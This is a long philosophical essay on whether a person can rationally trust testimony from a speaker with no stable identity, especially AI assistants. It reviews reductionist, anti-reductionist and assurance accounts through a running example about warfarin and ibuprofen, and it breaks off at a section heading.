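# How people can rationally trust testimony from a speaker with no stable identity

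## Testimony, trust and what a speaker's identity normally does

Testimony is telling someone, in speech or writing, that something is so. People rely on it for most of what they know about history, medicine and distant countries, and even for their own date of birth. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over what makes it rational to believe something because somebody said it. Nearly all of them had in mind a speaker whom the hearer could recognise again, question and blame. Much of what people now read does not clearly come from such a speaker. Some of it is unsigned, some has hundreds of authors, and some comes from AI assistants, which are computer systems that answer questions in fluent sentences with no individual author.

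Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has a headache and wants to know whether she can also take ibuprofen, a common painkiller. Her pharmacist, whom she has known for ten years, tells her not to, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. She could get the same warning from an unsigned leaflet by the door, an article in an online encyclopedia with several hundred editors, or the AI assistant on her phone. The warning is correct, so she will end up with a true belief whichever source she consults. It does not follow that she would be equally reasonable to believe each of them.

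A person has justification for a belief when she has good grounds for it or, on some accounts, when she formed it by a reliable process. Knowledge also requires that the belief be true, and not just by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable. One day Fred invents a story about where their friend Barney has been, and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same grounds for believing Fred as on any other day, yet she does not seem to know where Barney was. So whether a hearer gains knowledge can depend on how the speaker came to say something, even when the hearer cannot find that out.

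A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. If the woman's doctor tells her that the leaflet is wrong, she has a reason to think its warning about ibuprofen is false. If she notices that the leaflet dates from 1987, she has a reason to doubt the source, even though the warning may still be true. Further information can also remove a defeater. If she then finds a note on the back that the leaflet was revised last year, she no longer has that reason for doubt.

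### Relying and trusting

People say they trust pharmacists and thermometers, but philosophers mostly reserve the word for people. In Richard Holton's account, relying on something means planning on its happening, which a person can do while having doubts. Trust is reliance plus something else, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a long dispute over what that is. The best-known test, Annette Baier's, is whether a failure could be a betrayal. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but only a person can betray her. Other theorists see no need for this distinction and hold that trusting someone is simply judging that the risk of relying on them is low.

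A single piece of testimony can involve both attitudes. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, imagines a woman who tells a man that it is noon and sees that he does not believe her. She has no cause to feel slighted if he doubts her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post, but she does if he doubts her word. Likewise, a customer may trust her pharmacist but have misgivings about the pharmacist's database.

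An AI assistant is harder to classify. A belief based on a device's output, without trusting the device as a person, is an instrument-based belief, and it can be entirely rational. But the assistant produces a sentence about warfarin, whereas a thermometer gives a reading that somebody has to interpret. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that standard theories nonetheless exclude the assistant from testimony proper, because they require a testifier who has intentions, who can bear responsibility and whom others can trust. Elizabeth Fricker, one of the philosophers he discusses, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", but grants that a traveller who learns the announcement is automatic does not thereby lose her grounds for believing it. So whether a belief is rational does not depend on whether its source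 counts as testimony proper, and on the broad definition of testimony the assistant's warning does count.

Rational trust also differs from the trust people feel. Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, so either can be present without the other. The woman might have excellent evidence for trusting a pharmacist who has become careless without her knowing, in which case her trust would be justified but misplaced. She might also feel great confidence in a source because of its relaxed manner, or very little because of its bad typesetting, but neither feeling would show how much confidence the source deserved. Psychologists can measure how much trust people feel, but how much they ought to feel depends on their grounds for it, and philosophers disagree about those grounds.

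### Three accounts of why hearers may believe

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, drawn from sources other than testimony, to believe what a speaker says. In the classic statement of this view, *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argued that our confidence in witnesses comes only from having observed that reports usually match the facts. Some reductionists ask for evidence that people in general tell the truth, while Elizabeth Fricker asks for evidence about the particular speaker on the particular occasion. Reductionists require positive reasons partly because they fear gullibility. Without this requirement, a reader could justifiably believe any blogger she had no particular reason to doubt.

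Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is reason not to. Thomas Reid traced this to two natural dispositions, to speak the truth and to believe what others tell us, in a 1764 passage quoted in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller 2010). Reid thought that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. The leading modern defenders of the view are C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge. Coady argues against Hume partly on the practical ground that nobody has time to check enough reports at first hand to establish that testimony is reliable.

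Defenders of the assurance view argue that both camps overlook what is special about telling. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. He argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that taking this responsibility gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe from ordinary evidence. Hinchman similarly treats telling as an invitation to trust, which the hearer can accept or turn down.

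The speaker's identity plays a different role in each of these theories. A reductionist like Fricker can use it to collect evidence. Anti-reductionists can do without it until they have a reason for suspicion. The assurance view seems to require it from the start, because someone has to take responsibility for the testimony.

### What a stable identity does for a hearer

A speaker's stable identity is whatever lets a hearer recognise the speaker from one occasion to the next and hold them to what they said before. It does three jobs, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary life because a single person naturally does all three.

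A speaker's identity links past statements to present ones. A woman remembers that her pharmacist was right about an antibiotic last spring and about some eye drops before that, and those successes support today's answer because the same man gave all three. Over time she learns his track record, which is the known proportion of his past statements on a given kind of question that were correct. Hume gave a crude version of this calculation, in which one weighs the favourable cases against the unfavourable. A hundred against fifty leaves one doubtful, while a hundred against one gives strong assurance. The calculation assumes that the right cases have been counted. If she counts the answers of ten pharmacists together, she gets a figure for pharmacists in that town, which may be useful but could be badly wrong about her own.

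Identity also lets the hearer hold the speaker to account. On Hinchman's view, a person who has been told something may, when challenged, demand a reason from the speaker. If he cannot supply one, he has misled her in a way that he has not misled an eavesdropper. Hume observed that people feel shame when caught in a falsehood, and he thought the best witnesses were those with a good deal of reputation to lose. He treated this fear of disgrace as further evidence that a witness is honest. The assurance theorists Moran and Hinchman hold instead that the speaker's responsibility gives the hearer a reason to believe that does not derive from evidence.

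Identity also lets a hearer treat a speaker's statements as one set of commitments and check them against each other. Suppose the pharmacist warned against ibuprofen in March and recommends it in June. He has contradicted himself, and his customer can ask which answer he stands by. If two pharmacists gave the two answers, one of them is probably mistaken, and she cannot tell which. Their disagreement is still a reason for suspicion, as Hume said of conflicting witnesses, but neither has contradicted himself or has to explain what the other said.

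The pharmacist does all three jobs, though his record with this customer is thin, because being right about eye drops is modest evidence about blood thinners. The leaflet does hardly any of them. She has nobody to question, and she cannot connect it with earlier leaflets unless it has a publisher's mark or belongs to a recognisable series. But the printed text doesn't change, so she can still compare its pages for contradictions and show her doctor the same words next week.

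The encyclopedia has a lasting name and so can have a track record, but that record belongs to the site or its medical articles, not to whoever wrote the sentence about warfarin. Wikipedia's public history shows which account made each change, so a reader with patience can often trace the sentence to an editor, usually one with an invented name. She can complain, and someone may correct the article, but no one has personally assured her that the sentence is true. Editors do expect the encyclopedia to be consistent, and if its articles on ibuprofen and warfarin contradicted each other, they would regard that as a fault in the encyclopedia rather than a difference of opinion between two authors.

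The assistant's identity does these three jobs less well, even though it has a name and a familiar manner, gives reasons on request, and apologises when a user corrects it. The company that runs it can change the system behind the name without notice, so the good answers the woman remembers from March may have come from a different system than the one she uses in June. Its reasons may be good, and she can check them, but it has no licence or reputation of its own to lose. Freiman notes that philosophers who consider errors in computer output usually hold the people and organisations behind the machine responsible. Statements within one conversation do form something like a body of commitments, because the earlier text remains available to the system. But if she starts a new conversation the next day, she may get a different answer, and the system won't take the first exchange into account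 unless a memory feature carries it over.

### Unknown, hidden, collective and artificial speakers

The word "anonymous" covers several situations, so calling the assistant an anonymous source leaves its situation unclear. A stranger who gives a traveller directions to her hotel is not anonymous in the relevant sense, because he has a stable identity even though she has no history with him. She can look at him, ask how he knows and come back to the same corner if he was wrong. An anonymous speaker is someone the audience cannot identify, though a court order or a careless remark may reveal who it is. Goldberg has argued that anonymity itself lowers what hearers may expect of an assertion. A pseudonymous speaker keeps a lasting name that hides who they are. A blogger who writes about drug interactions for ten years under an invented name can build up a track record, contradict herself and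 lose her readers' respect, and she avoids only the consequences that depend on someone knowing who she is.

Group testimony raises a different difficulty, because a statement made by a body such as a committee or company need not match what any member believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Deborah Tollefsen about the United Nations Population Commission, which has 47 members and issued a report in 2002. If the report contained one sentence comparing population trends in North, Central and South America, and separate researchers had studied each region without conferring, no member would have believed the whole sentence or had the evidence for it until the report came out. The Commission would still appear to have testified to it. The Commission is an identifiable speaker, but no individual mind formed the claim before the report made it.

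An AI assistant differs from all of these because it has no hidden author to unmask and no committee whose members each contributed part of the answer. A person could know everything about how the reply came about and still be unsure who said it.

### What produces an assistant's answer

Most AI assistants run on a language model, a very large mathematical function that predicts text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the process. The system splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These pass through many layers of calculation, in which each position in the text draws on information from earlier positions. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. After "warfarin and ibuprofen together raise the risk of", a good model will give "bleeding" a high probability. The system picks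 a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the choice can be partly random, the same question can lead to different wording, and sometimes to different advice.

Several things in this process could be the speaker. One is the model, the trained network fixed by its design and numerical weights, which can run in many conversations at once. Another is the hardware, though it is a poor match for any one conversation, since successive replies may come from machines in New York, Texas and California, and each machine serves many users at a time. A third is the virtual instance, which is one model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains this idea with the philosopher David Chalmers's comparison to an online shopping cart, which exists on many machines around the world, although the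 shopper deals with one cart and finds her items in it.

A conversation can also change models partway through, for instance when the company's software sends a hard question to a slower model built for reasoning. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore describes the user's partner as a virtual entity bound to a thread. A thread is a conversation carried on by a sequence of instances, possibly of different models, each taking over the earlier context. Another candidate is the persona, the character that a model presents to the user, with its typical manner and apparent values. Anthropic, for example, trains its assistant Claude with a document that describes such a character. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery, and some call these directions persona vectors, but *This Is So Claude!* (2026)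 points out that a persona in that technical sense is not a person. The last candidate is the company, which offers the assistant to the public under its own brand.

Philosophers dispute which of these, if any, should count as the speaker. The more immediate problem for the woman with the headache is that different things now serve the purposes that one man's identity served at the pharmacy. Any test of the answers' accuracy applies to a particular model. She can check statements against each other only within one thread. Any complaint she makes will go to the company, while she recognises the persona from one day to the next and may well feel that she trusts it.

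## The view that testimony needs someone who can answer for it

The pharmacist can answer for his warning about ibuprofen, but nobody can answer for the assistant's. Some philosophers reserve the word "testimony" for statements that a speaker can answer for. By that standard, the assistant has not told the woman anything, even if its warning is accurate.

### What a speaker offers by telling

The philosopher J. L. Austin compared telling with promising. If a colleague promises to chair a meeting, other people can rely on that promise and make their own promises based on it. Austin thought that saying "I know" works in the same way. The listener may then say that he knows too, at second hand, and the speaker is responsible if her word gets him into trouble. Hinchman agrees but sees a puzzle. The listener may have no idea what the speaker's grounds are, so it is unclear how her right to believe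 something could become his. If he believes her because he has noticed that she is usually right, he is relying on his own judgement of her, and the fault seems to be his if that judgement is bad.

Hinchman's answer depends on the difference between telling people something and merely asserting it in their presence. Stephen and Anna are going home from a visit to her parents, and Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother. Telling her so would start a quarrel, so he murmurs, as if to himself, that her mother looked sad and that some of Anna's remarks seemed a bit cruel. If the trick works, Anna learns what Stephen believes, and she may come to agree if she thinks he is a good judge of such things. But she cannot demand that he justify himself, because he does not seem to have been talking to her.

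If telling worked only by supplying evidence, Stephen would gain nothing by this manoeuvre, since Anna would get the same evidence of his opinion either way. Hinchman concludes that telling someone something offers them more than evidence. On his definition, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer something when the speaker asserts it with the intention that the hearer gain access to an entitlement to believe it by recognising that intention, and the hearer does recognise it. A defeater can still remove the entitlement. The hearer gains access to the entitlement by understanding the offer, but acquires it only if he also trusts the speaker. Unlike Hinchman, the anti-reductionist Tyler Burge does not make the entitlement depend on trust.

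Speakers can also withdraw the offer. Someone who says "don't take my word for it, look it up" still asserts the claim, but is no longer telling it in Hinchman's sense, and has sent the hearer elsewhere for reasons to believe it. Many chatbots warn users that their answers may contain mistakes and should be checked. On this account, the warning has much the same effect, and it would weaken any assurance the company might otherwise seem to give.

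Moran also treats the speaker's responsibility as central, and a reviewer of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, gives an example. A man on a couch can tell his friend that there is beer in the fridge, or he can get up and walk to the fridge, obviously wanting another beer. Either way the friend has a reason to think there is beer, but the man accepts responsibility for the truth of that belief only if he tells him. If a third person then doubts that there is beer, the friend can say he was told and leave the man to defend the claim. If he had only watched the man walk to the fridge, he would have to defend his own inference.

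Paul Faulkner also compares telling with promising. A person who trusts a promise presumes that it is genuine and that the promiser can keep it. Faulkner (2021) argues that a person who trusts a speaker similarly presumes that he is truthful and in a position to know. According to Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, Faulkner's theory also holds that the hearer expects her dependence on the speaker to move him to be honest. The customer expects the pharmacist to take care partly because he can see that she is relying on him, and she would hold it against him if her reliance made no difference to him.

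Critics doubt that assurance is separate from evidence. The reviewer of Moran's book points out that many philosophers use "reason" and "evidence" interchangeably, in which case an assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence. People are less willing to vouch for what they doubt, so a claim is more likely to be true if someone has vouched for it. A liar can also give an assurance as easily as an honest person. Moran allows for this by holding that an assurance always gives the hearer some reason to believe the claim, but a good reason only if the speaker is sincere and has taken proper care to find out whether it is true.

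Hearers also need evidence to tell whether they have received an assurance. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a reply to Moran, cites a Louisiana case in which a suspect asked the police for "a lawyer, dog" and the courts did not accept that he had clearly requested a lawyer. Listeners decide what a speaker has taken responsibility for partly by considering who is speaking and where. If the assistant's answer includes the words "I can assure you", the woman still has to work out whether anyone has given her an assurance.

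### What a reader loses when the speaker is anonymous

The argument about anonymous speech does not depend on assurance being a special kind of reason. Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, starts by defining a speaker as anonymous to an audience if nobody in it is in a position to learn who produced the message, the speaker can reasonably expect this to continue, and both hold because the speaker's identity is in some way hidden. The last condition is needed to exclude Sally, who publishes a book under her own name but whose readers do not know who wrote it because they never look at the cover.

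In *Sincerely, Anonymous*, Paterson (2020) argues that speech is anonymous only when someone intentionally prevents the audience from identifying the speaker. Two strangers who shout their names at each other in a loud, dark nightclub remain unidentified, but they are not anonymous because they are trying to be known. Paterson also distinguishes unsigned books from ancient texts whose authors' names have been lost. A reader who sees that an author chose to hide can trust the text less, and can also ask why the author hid and perhaps conclude that they feared retaliation.

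An AI assistant is not anonymous by either definition, because nobody is hiding an author. But its user is in much the same position as Goldberg's reader, and most of his argument is about what such a reader lacks, regardless of why.

Goldberg assumes that assertion has a norm, meaning a standard that a speaker must meet for the assertion to be proper. Some philosophers say speakers must know what they assert, and others say adequate evidence is enough, but his argument works with either standard. He also assumes that all competent speakers know there is such a standard and can usually tell when someone is making an assertion. If a man says that a bridge is closed, his listeners know that he should not have said it unless he has the required grounds. They may ask him how he knows, and he will expect to have to answer.

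This shared knowledge does not yet justify anyone in believing that the bridge is closed. On a minimal view, a listener may infer only that the speaker accepts an obligation to have proper grounds, and people sometimes fail to meet obligations they accept. The philosopher Angus Ross argues that when an action is subject to a rule, observers may presume that the person is following it unless they have definite reason to think otherwise, so a listener may presume that the speaker does have proper grounds. Goldberg thinks even this presumption is not enough to justify belief. An extremely gullible man might hear an honest and competent speaker who gives no cause for doubt, but he would have believed a liar just as readily, so the lack of warning signs does not justify his belief. To be justified, a hearer must be someone who would probably have noticed any warning signs and withheld belief.

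Hearers bridge this gap with information about the speaker, the act of speaking, the content of the claim and the context. The woman at the pharmacy knows that her pharmacist is qualified, sees whether he hesitates, can compare his warning with what she has read about warfarin, and hears it across a pharmacy counter. She would get less information from a stranger in the street, although she could still watch his face and judge how sure he sounded. A newspaper reader relies heavily on context, since the paper's reputation backs a reporter she has never heard of.

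The reader of an anonymous text knows nothing about the writer's background or motives, cannot observe the writer's manner except through the text, and may not know where the text came from or whom it was meant for. She can still check the content against what she already knows and, if the text is long enough, check whether its parts fit together. Sometimes this is enough, as when an expert recognises that only someone who understood the subject could have written a particular paragraph. But Goldberg also imagines a reader who finds a website about a place or period she knows almost nothing about. The site doesn't ramble, contradict itself or offend common sense. She would probably not notice if somebody had made it all up.

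Her difficulty may be greater with an assistant than with an anonymous human writer. A person who can write a detailed, plausible paragraph about blood thinners has probably studied them. A language model can write one on almost any subject, including those on which it makes mistakes. Its answers may still be mostly good, but their plausibility helps the reader less in telling good answers from bad ones.

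Goldberg also argues that ordinary speakers face pressure to be careful, because they can lose a job, a friend or the trust of their community over a careless claim. The pressure is stronger when the penalty is more severe or exposure is more likely, and it affects only speakers who are aware of it. Anonymity removes most of this pressure because nobody can trace the claim back, so even a scrupulous person may check less and exaggerate more. Readers can work this out, and writers know that they can, so both come to expect less of anonymous assertions than of signed ones.

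Goldberg infers that readers have a general reason to doubt anonymous claims, though good evidence for a particular claim can outweigh it. Two equally knowledgeable and careful people might encounter the same claim from the same woman, one face to face and the other in an unsigned post, and only the first would be justified in believing it. He also concludes that anonymous assertions no longer convey that the speaker has the authority needed to warrant belief, and he expects this conclusion to meet the most resistance. He allows that other arrangements can restore what anonymity takes away, for example when an editor or institution screens unsigned claims and answers for those it lets through.

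The point about pressure applies less neatly to an AI assistant. An anonymous blogger may grow careless because her reputation under her real name is safe. A language model has no second identity to protect, so it lacks that reason for carelessness. But fear of disgrace doesn't keep its answers accurate either, and the woman with the headache needs to know what, if anything, does.

### Whether a machine can assert anything

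Goldberg's argument is only about assertions, and many philosophers deny that a machine can make one. *Can Conversational AIs Testify?* (Faria, 2024) summarises the orthodox view, on which chatbots cannot testify because a testifier must believe what it says, have intentions and bear responsibility.

Bernard Williams gave an early argument of this sort in 1973, which Álvarez and Espinosa discuss. He granted that a machine might select an answer from its data and display it as correct, but he thought it could not be insincere. If something came between the machine's normal inner state and its output and made it display a different answer, the machine would have broken down, whereas a person who lies has not. For Williams, being able to say what one does not believe is part of having beliefs, so machines could assert things only in a figurative sense.

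Jennifer Lackey's best-known example casts doubt on how much the speaker's own belief matters. A creationist schoolteacher thinks the theory of evolution is false, but she considers it her duty to teach it and does so accurately from reliable books. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge from her, even though she does not believe what she tells them and so cannot know it herself. If that is right, a language model's lack of beliefs would not by itself prevent users from gaining knowledge from it.

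Critics of the example reply that the teacher learned the theory from somebody who does know it, and that the knowledge reaches the pupils through her. One could say something similar about an assistant, since pharmacologists who understood warfarin wrote much of what a model learns about it. But this route is much harder to follow, because training blends many texts into one set of numerical weights, and the resulting model can produce a sentence that no pharmacologist wrote. The teacher also remains responsible for her lessons, and a parent can complain to her if she gets a fact wrong. So her case counts against requiring belief but does not support testimony without responsibility. Faria lists Lackey among those who think conversational AI cannot testify.

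According to Álvarez and Espinosa, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn hold that a machine can be responsible for its outputs only if those outputs have the function of describing how things are and the machine is open to sanction. To be open to sanction, it must be sensitive to others keeping track of its credibility, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think a language-based system could meet every condition except the last. If users stop believing a chatbot, the company may suffer, but Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which the chatbot does.

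In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) base a more general argument on the claim, which most writers on the ethics of AI accept, that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. They explain this claim by arguing that a responsible agent must be capable of remorse and a fitting object of punishment. People distinguish remorse from annoyance by faces and voices, so they cannot recognize remorse in a machine that has neither an expressive face nor an expressive voice. Readers who reject this explanation can still accept the argument if they agree for some other reason that machines are not responsible.

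The other premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to what follows from it and to giving reasons if challenged. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being made of aluminium. Speakers are also committed to acting in line with what they say. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire but does not think of running away. The child has produced the sentence without grasping what it commits a speaker to. If asserting is an act for which the speaker is responsible, and machines cannot be responsible, then machines cannot assert. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless some human being vouches for them.

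Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this because somebody, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, has nearly always vouched for a machine already. Problems arise when users hold someone responsible for answers that person never endorsed or cannot check. A person who vouches for a machine must, when challenged, give a reason to think it reliable, and "the machine said so" is only an excuse. Who is qualified to vouch depends on standards that a community sets and may later revise. For this reason, Sparrow and Flenady say that people can hide the gap but never close it.

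Sparrow and Flenady's argument has to rest on responsibility if it is to apply to machines in general. They note that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light, and they take this as evidence against its having the concept "red". Driverless cars, however, do stop at red lights. The argument also assumes that the responsibility involved in asserting is moral. A critic could agree that nobody can justly punish a language model and still hold that a speaker needs only to give reasons when asked and correct mistakes when others point them out. Assistants do both, if imperfectly. Whether that is enough depends on whether a speaker must have something at stake in being right, as Butlin and Viebahn believe.

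*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong by a writer using the name TsviBT, makes a less technical version of the case. It is aimed mainly at people who publish text from a large language model (LLM) as though they had written it. TsviBT describes a sentence written by an LLM as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". TsviBT wants writers to stake some reputation on what they assert, so that readers can keep a record of who is reliable on which subjects. TsviBT also thinks readers need to be able to cross-examine a writer and trace claims to their source. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has one accuser, not two, and he can find this out only if people say where their claims come from.

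One commenter objected to the essay's claim that no mind behind the text is investigating or will correct itself, saying that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking had written code and corrected its own work during a scientific task. TsviBT replied that the essay meant investigation that creates new and interesting concepts. That is a much narrower claim, and a source can be right about drug interactions without creating new concepts. Another commenter observed that almost the same complaint applies to anyone who hires a human ghostwriter. The essay itself grants that LLM text would not be the poster's own testimony even if the models had minds. Its best argument is therefore about people who present generated text as their own, and it has less force against a woman who asks her assistant a question and knows what is answering.

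### Calling it testimony anyway

Other philosophers respond by changing the definition. In earlier work with Boaz Miller, Freiman proposed the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output, such as an airport announcement, that is designed to resemble testimony and to conform to a standard close to the one for human speakers. Álvarez and Espinosa doubt that the idea extends to chatbots. One can nearly always trace an announcement to people who intended it and are responsible for it, but nobody can predict exactly what a chatbot will produce, so it is hard to see how its sentences conform to anyone's standard.

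Freiman later proposed the concept of "AI-testimony", which avoids this problem by requiring less. The output must express a proposition, meaning something that can be true or false. The system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and the audience must experience it as similar to what a human speaker would produce. The assistant's warning about ibuprofen meets these conditions, and so would an equally fluent message saying that the two drugs are safe together. The concept lets philosophers discuss such outputs without attributing intentions to machines, but an output can qualify as AI-testimony even if no one would be justified in believing it.

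*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) starts from how people behave. It uses a distinction that Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig between an informant, whom one engages as a speaker, and a mere source of information. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated but do not wonder whether it is honest. They argue with AI systems, however, accept corrections from them, cite their answers and get irritated when they evade questions. Petruzella concludes that people already treat AI outputs as testimony in ordinary use, and so take on commitments about how to evaluate them. His main complaint is that the same people rely on what a system says about history or law but refuse to consider anything it says about its own inner states.

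One objection is that users only behave as if the machine were a speaker. Petruzella answers that if the behaviour is genuine, the commitments follow, and if it is an elaborate pretence, people should ask why they keep it up. But they may have a good reason to. Álvarez and Espinosa describe Fintan Mallory's proposal that users play a game of make-believe with chatbots, imagining, for example, that they are consulting an astrophysicist. A person can learn the distance to the moon this way, but if someone asks why she believes the figure, she will need a reason from outside the game.

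Petruzella concludes only that people should evaluate AI statements by the procedures they apply to other testimony, and he leaves open how much confidence the statements deserve. His evidence that people treat AI systems as informants is partly introspective, as he acknowledges. Even if he is right about the behaviour, it cannot supply the answerability that Moran and Hinchman say is missing. For example, a driver can argue with a satellite navigation system and later forgive it, but this does not make the system answerable for a wrong turn.

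### Which kind of justification is missing

Sparrow and Flenady's main example supports a weaker conclusion than their talk of worthless outputs, which suggests that nobody could be justified in believing an assistant unless someone vouched for it. The example is Brandom's parrot, which is trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot does not understand the words, and Brandom regards it as at most a measuring instrument. But he accepts that a listener who knows how reliably the squawk indicates red things may infer that something red is in view. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks, and they agree that a person might observe a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track the facts, and form beliefs accordingly.

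This is hard to reconcile with the claim that outputs are worthless as evidence until somebody vouches for them. The two are compatible if the person who draws the inference counts as the one who accepts responsibility. The woman with the headache could then vouch for the output herself, provided she had good grounds for thinking her assistant reliable about medicines, and her belief would be instrument-based. The demand for a responsible human would rule out much less than it first seemed to.

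Álvarez and Espinosa similarly say that a chatbot's statement is worth as much as the output of any other instrument, such as a tsunami alert. They intend this as a limit on its value. But a person on a beach who hears a tsunami alert has an excellent reason to run before she finds someone to take responsibility for it. Hinchman's example of the drive home has the same implication. Stephen owes Anna no explanation for a remark she seemed only to overhear, but she is justified in believing it if she has good evidence that he is a sound judge of such things.

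The woman does lack someone who can answer a challenge for her. If her sister asks how she knows that ibuprofen is dangerous for her, and the warning came from a pharmacist, she can say so and leave him to defend it. If it came from her assistant, she has to defend her reliance on the assistant herself. If the assistant is wrong, nobody has betrayed her, though she may have good reason to complain to the company. These are real losses, especially for someone who cannot judge medical evidence and would rather leave that to a professional, but they do not show that her belief is unjustified.

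Goldberg's argument threatens her more, because it concerns the ordinary evidence that any hearer needs. He allows a reader to accept an unattributed claim if she can confirm it independently or knows enough about the subject to recognise informed work. A pharmacist who reads the assistant's warning can easily do this, but the customer who needs the answer mostly cannot.

How much the missing speaker matters also depends on the claim. A commenter on the LessWrong essay imagines two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and anyone can easily verify the disproof. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a language model turned out to have written both posts, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless. The warning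 about warfarin falls somewhere between the two. Its value does not depend on any one person having witnessed something, but the woman cannot confirm it by calculation, so she needs another reason to think her assistant gets such things right.

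## The view that speech may be believed by default

Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer can be justified in believing a source without first having a reason to think it reliable. If they are right, the woman with the headache may be justified in believing her assistant's warning simply because she understands it and has no reason to doubt it.

*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) describes a man who asks a stranger where she grew up. She says Spokane. He has never heard of it, so she explains that it is in Washington State and that its weather is nothing like Seattle's. He has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. Anti-reductionists think he can reasonably believe her.

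This account requires the hearer to know less about the speaker than the other two do. In *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Graham (2018) points out that anyone who understands the sentence "cats are smaller than elephants" can tell that someone has asserted it. To learn that Phillip asserted it, the hearer has to recognise him by looking or listening. The default permission to believe depends only on understanding the assertion, so a hearer who never finds out who spoke still has that permission.

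### Reid on children and Coady on language

Reid called the disposition to speak the truth the principle of veracity, and the disposition to believe others the principle of credulity. His main evidence for credulity came from childhood. He argued that if people were naturally inclined neither to believe nor to disbelieve what they heard, they would believe nothing until they had tested it. Most could not find reasons to believe even a thousandth of what others tell them, and children could not be taught at all. He added that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as those grew, whereas a natural gift would be strongest in childhood and experience would then restrain it.

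Credulity serves people well only because the speakers around them are disposed to tell the truth. People are still credulous when they talk to an assistant, but Reid's account of human nature gives no reason to expect a machine to be disposed to tell the truth. Training might supply a substitute for that disposition, but whether it does depends on the particular system.

Coady rejects Hume's view that people have learned by observation that reports usually match the facts. If this were a discovery, he argues, it could have turned out otherwise, and there could be a community whose reports bore no relation to the facts. But nobody could learn such a community's language. If its members used a word as often when no tree was present as when one was, neither a visitor nor a child born there could work out that it meant "tree", and there would be no reason to call these utterances reports. The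 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* calls this a Davidsonian argument, after Donald Davidson, who held that interpreters can understand speakers only by assuming that they are mostly right.

At most, the argument shows that speakers must be right about plain matters often enough for others to learn the words. They could still be wrong about most medicines. The argument gives even less reason to trust a machine, because English words already have their meanings from human use, so a program could print only falsehoods about ibuprofen and still be intelligible.

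### From an intelligible sentence to a truthful source

Burge tried to ground default trust in the nature of reason. His paper *Content Preservation* (1993) proposes an acceptance principle, which says that a person may accept a proposition that she understands and that a source presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He calls this right to believe an entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that people can have an entitlement without knowing anything about what gives it to them, so a small child can have one.

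Burge argues that an intelligible assertion is itself a sign of truth. Producing a meaningful sentence and presenting it as true normally takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons, so such a sentence is a sign of a rational source, which in Graham's words could be "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob". Rational beings form beliefs in ways that tend towards truth, and they correct their mistakes, so a rational source is in turn a sign of truth, although any of these signs can mislead.

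A rational person may have good reason to lie, which is the obvious difficulty for this view. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar goes against that function even if the lie serves his own ends, and a hearer may presume that a speaker is not lying unless something suggests otherwise.

Graham accepts the principle but doubts this derivation of it. A thing can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, rabbits may flee from imagined dangers more often than from real ones, yet their alarm still helps keep them alive. Graham also notes that people learn much of what they report through perception, which Burge himself no longer considers necessarily reliable. Passing on beliefs, like storing them in memory, yields mostly true beliefs only if the original beliefs were mostly true. And even if reason functions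 to give the truth to the person reasoning, it is unclear why it should also function to give it to other people, since asserting something is an action and people weigh practical reasons when they decide how to act.

Graham agrees that speakers are mostly sincere, but he looks for an empirical explanation. If Burge is right, the default covers every rational source, whatever it is made of. If the default instead depends on facts about human social life, the reliability of human speakers is no reason to extend it to an AI assistant.

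### Burge on computer proof

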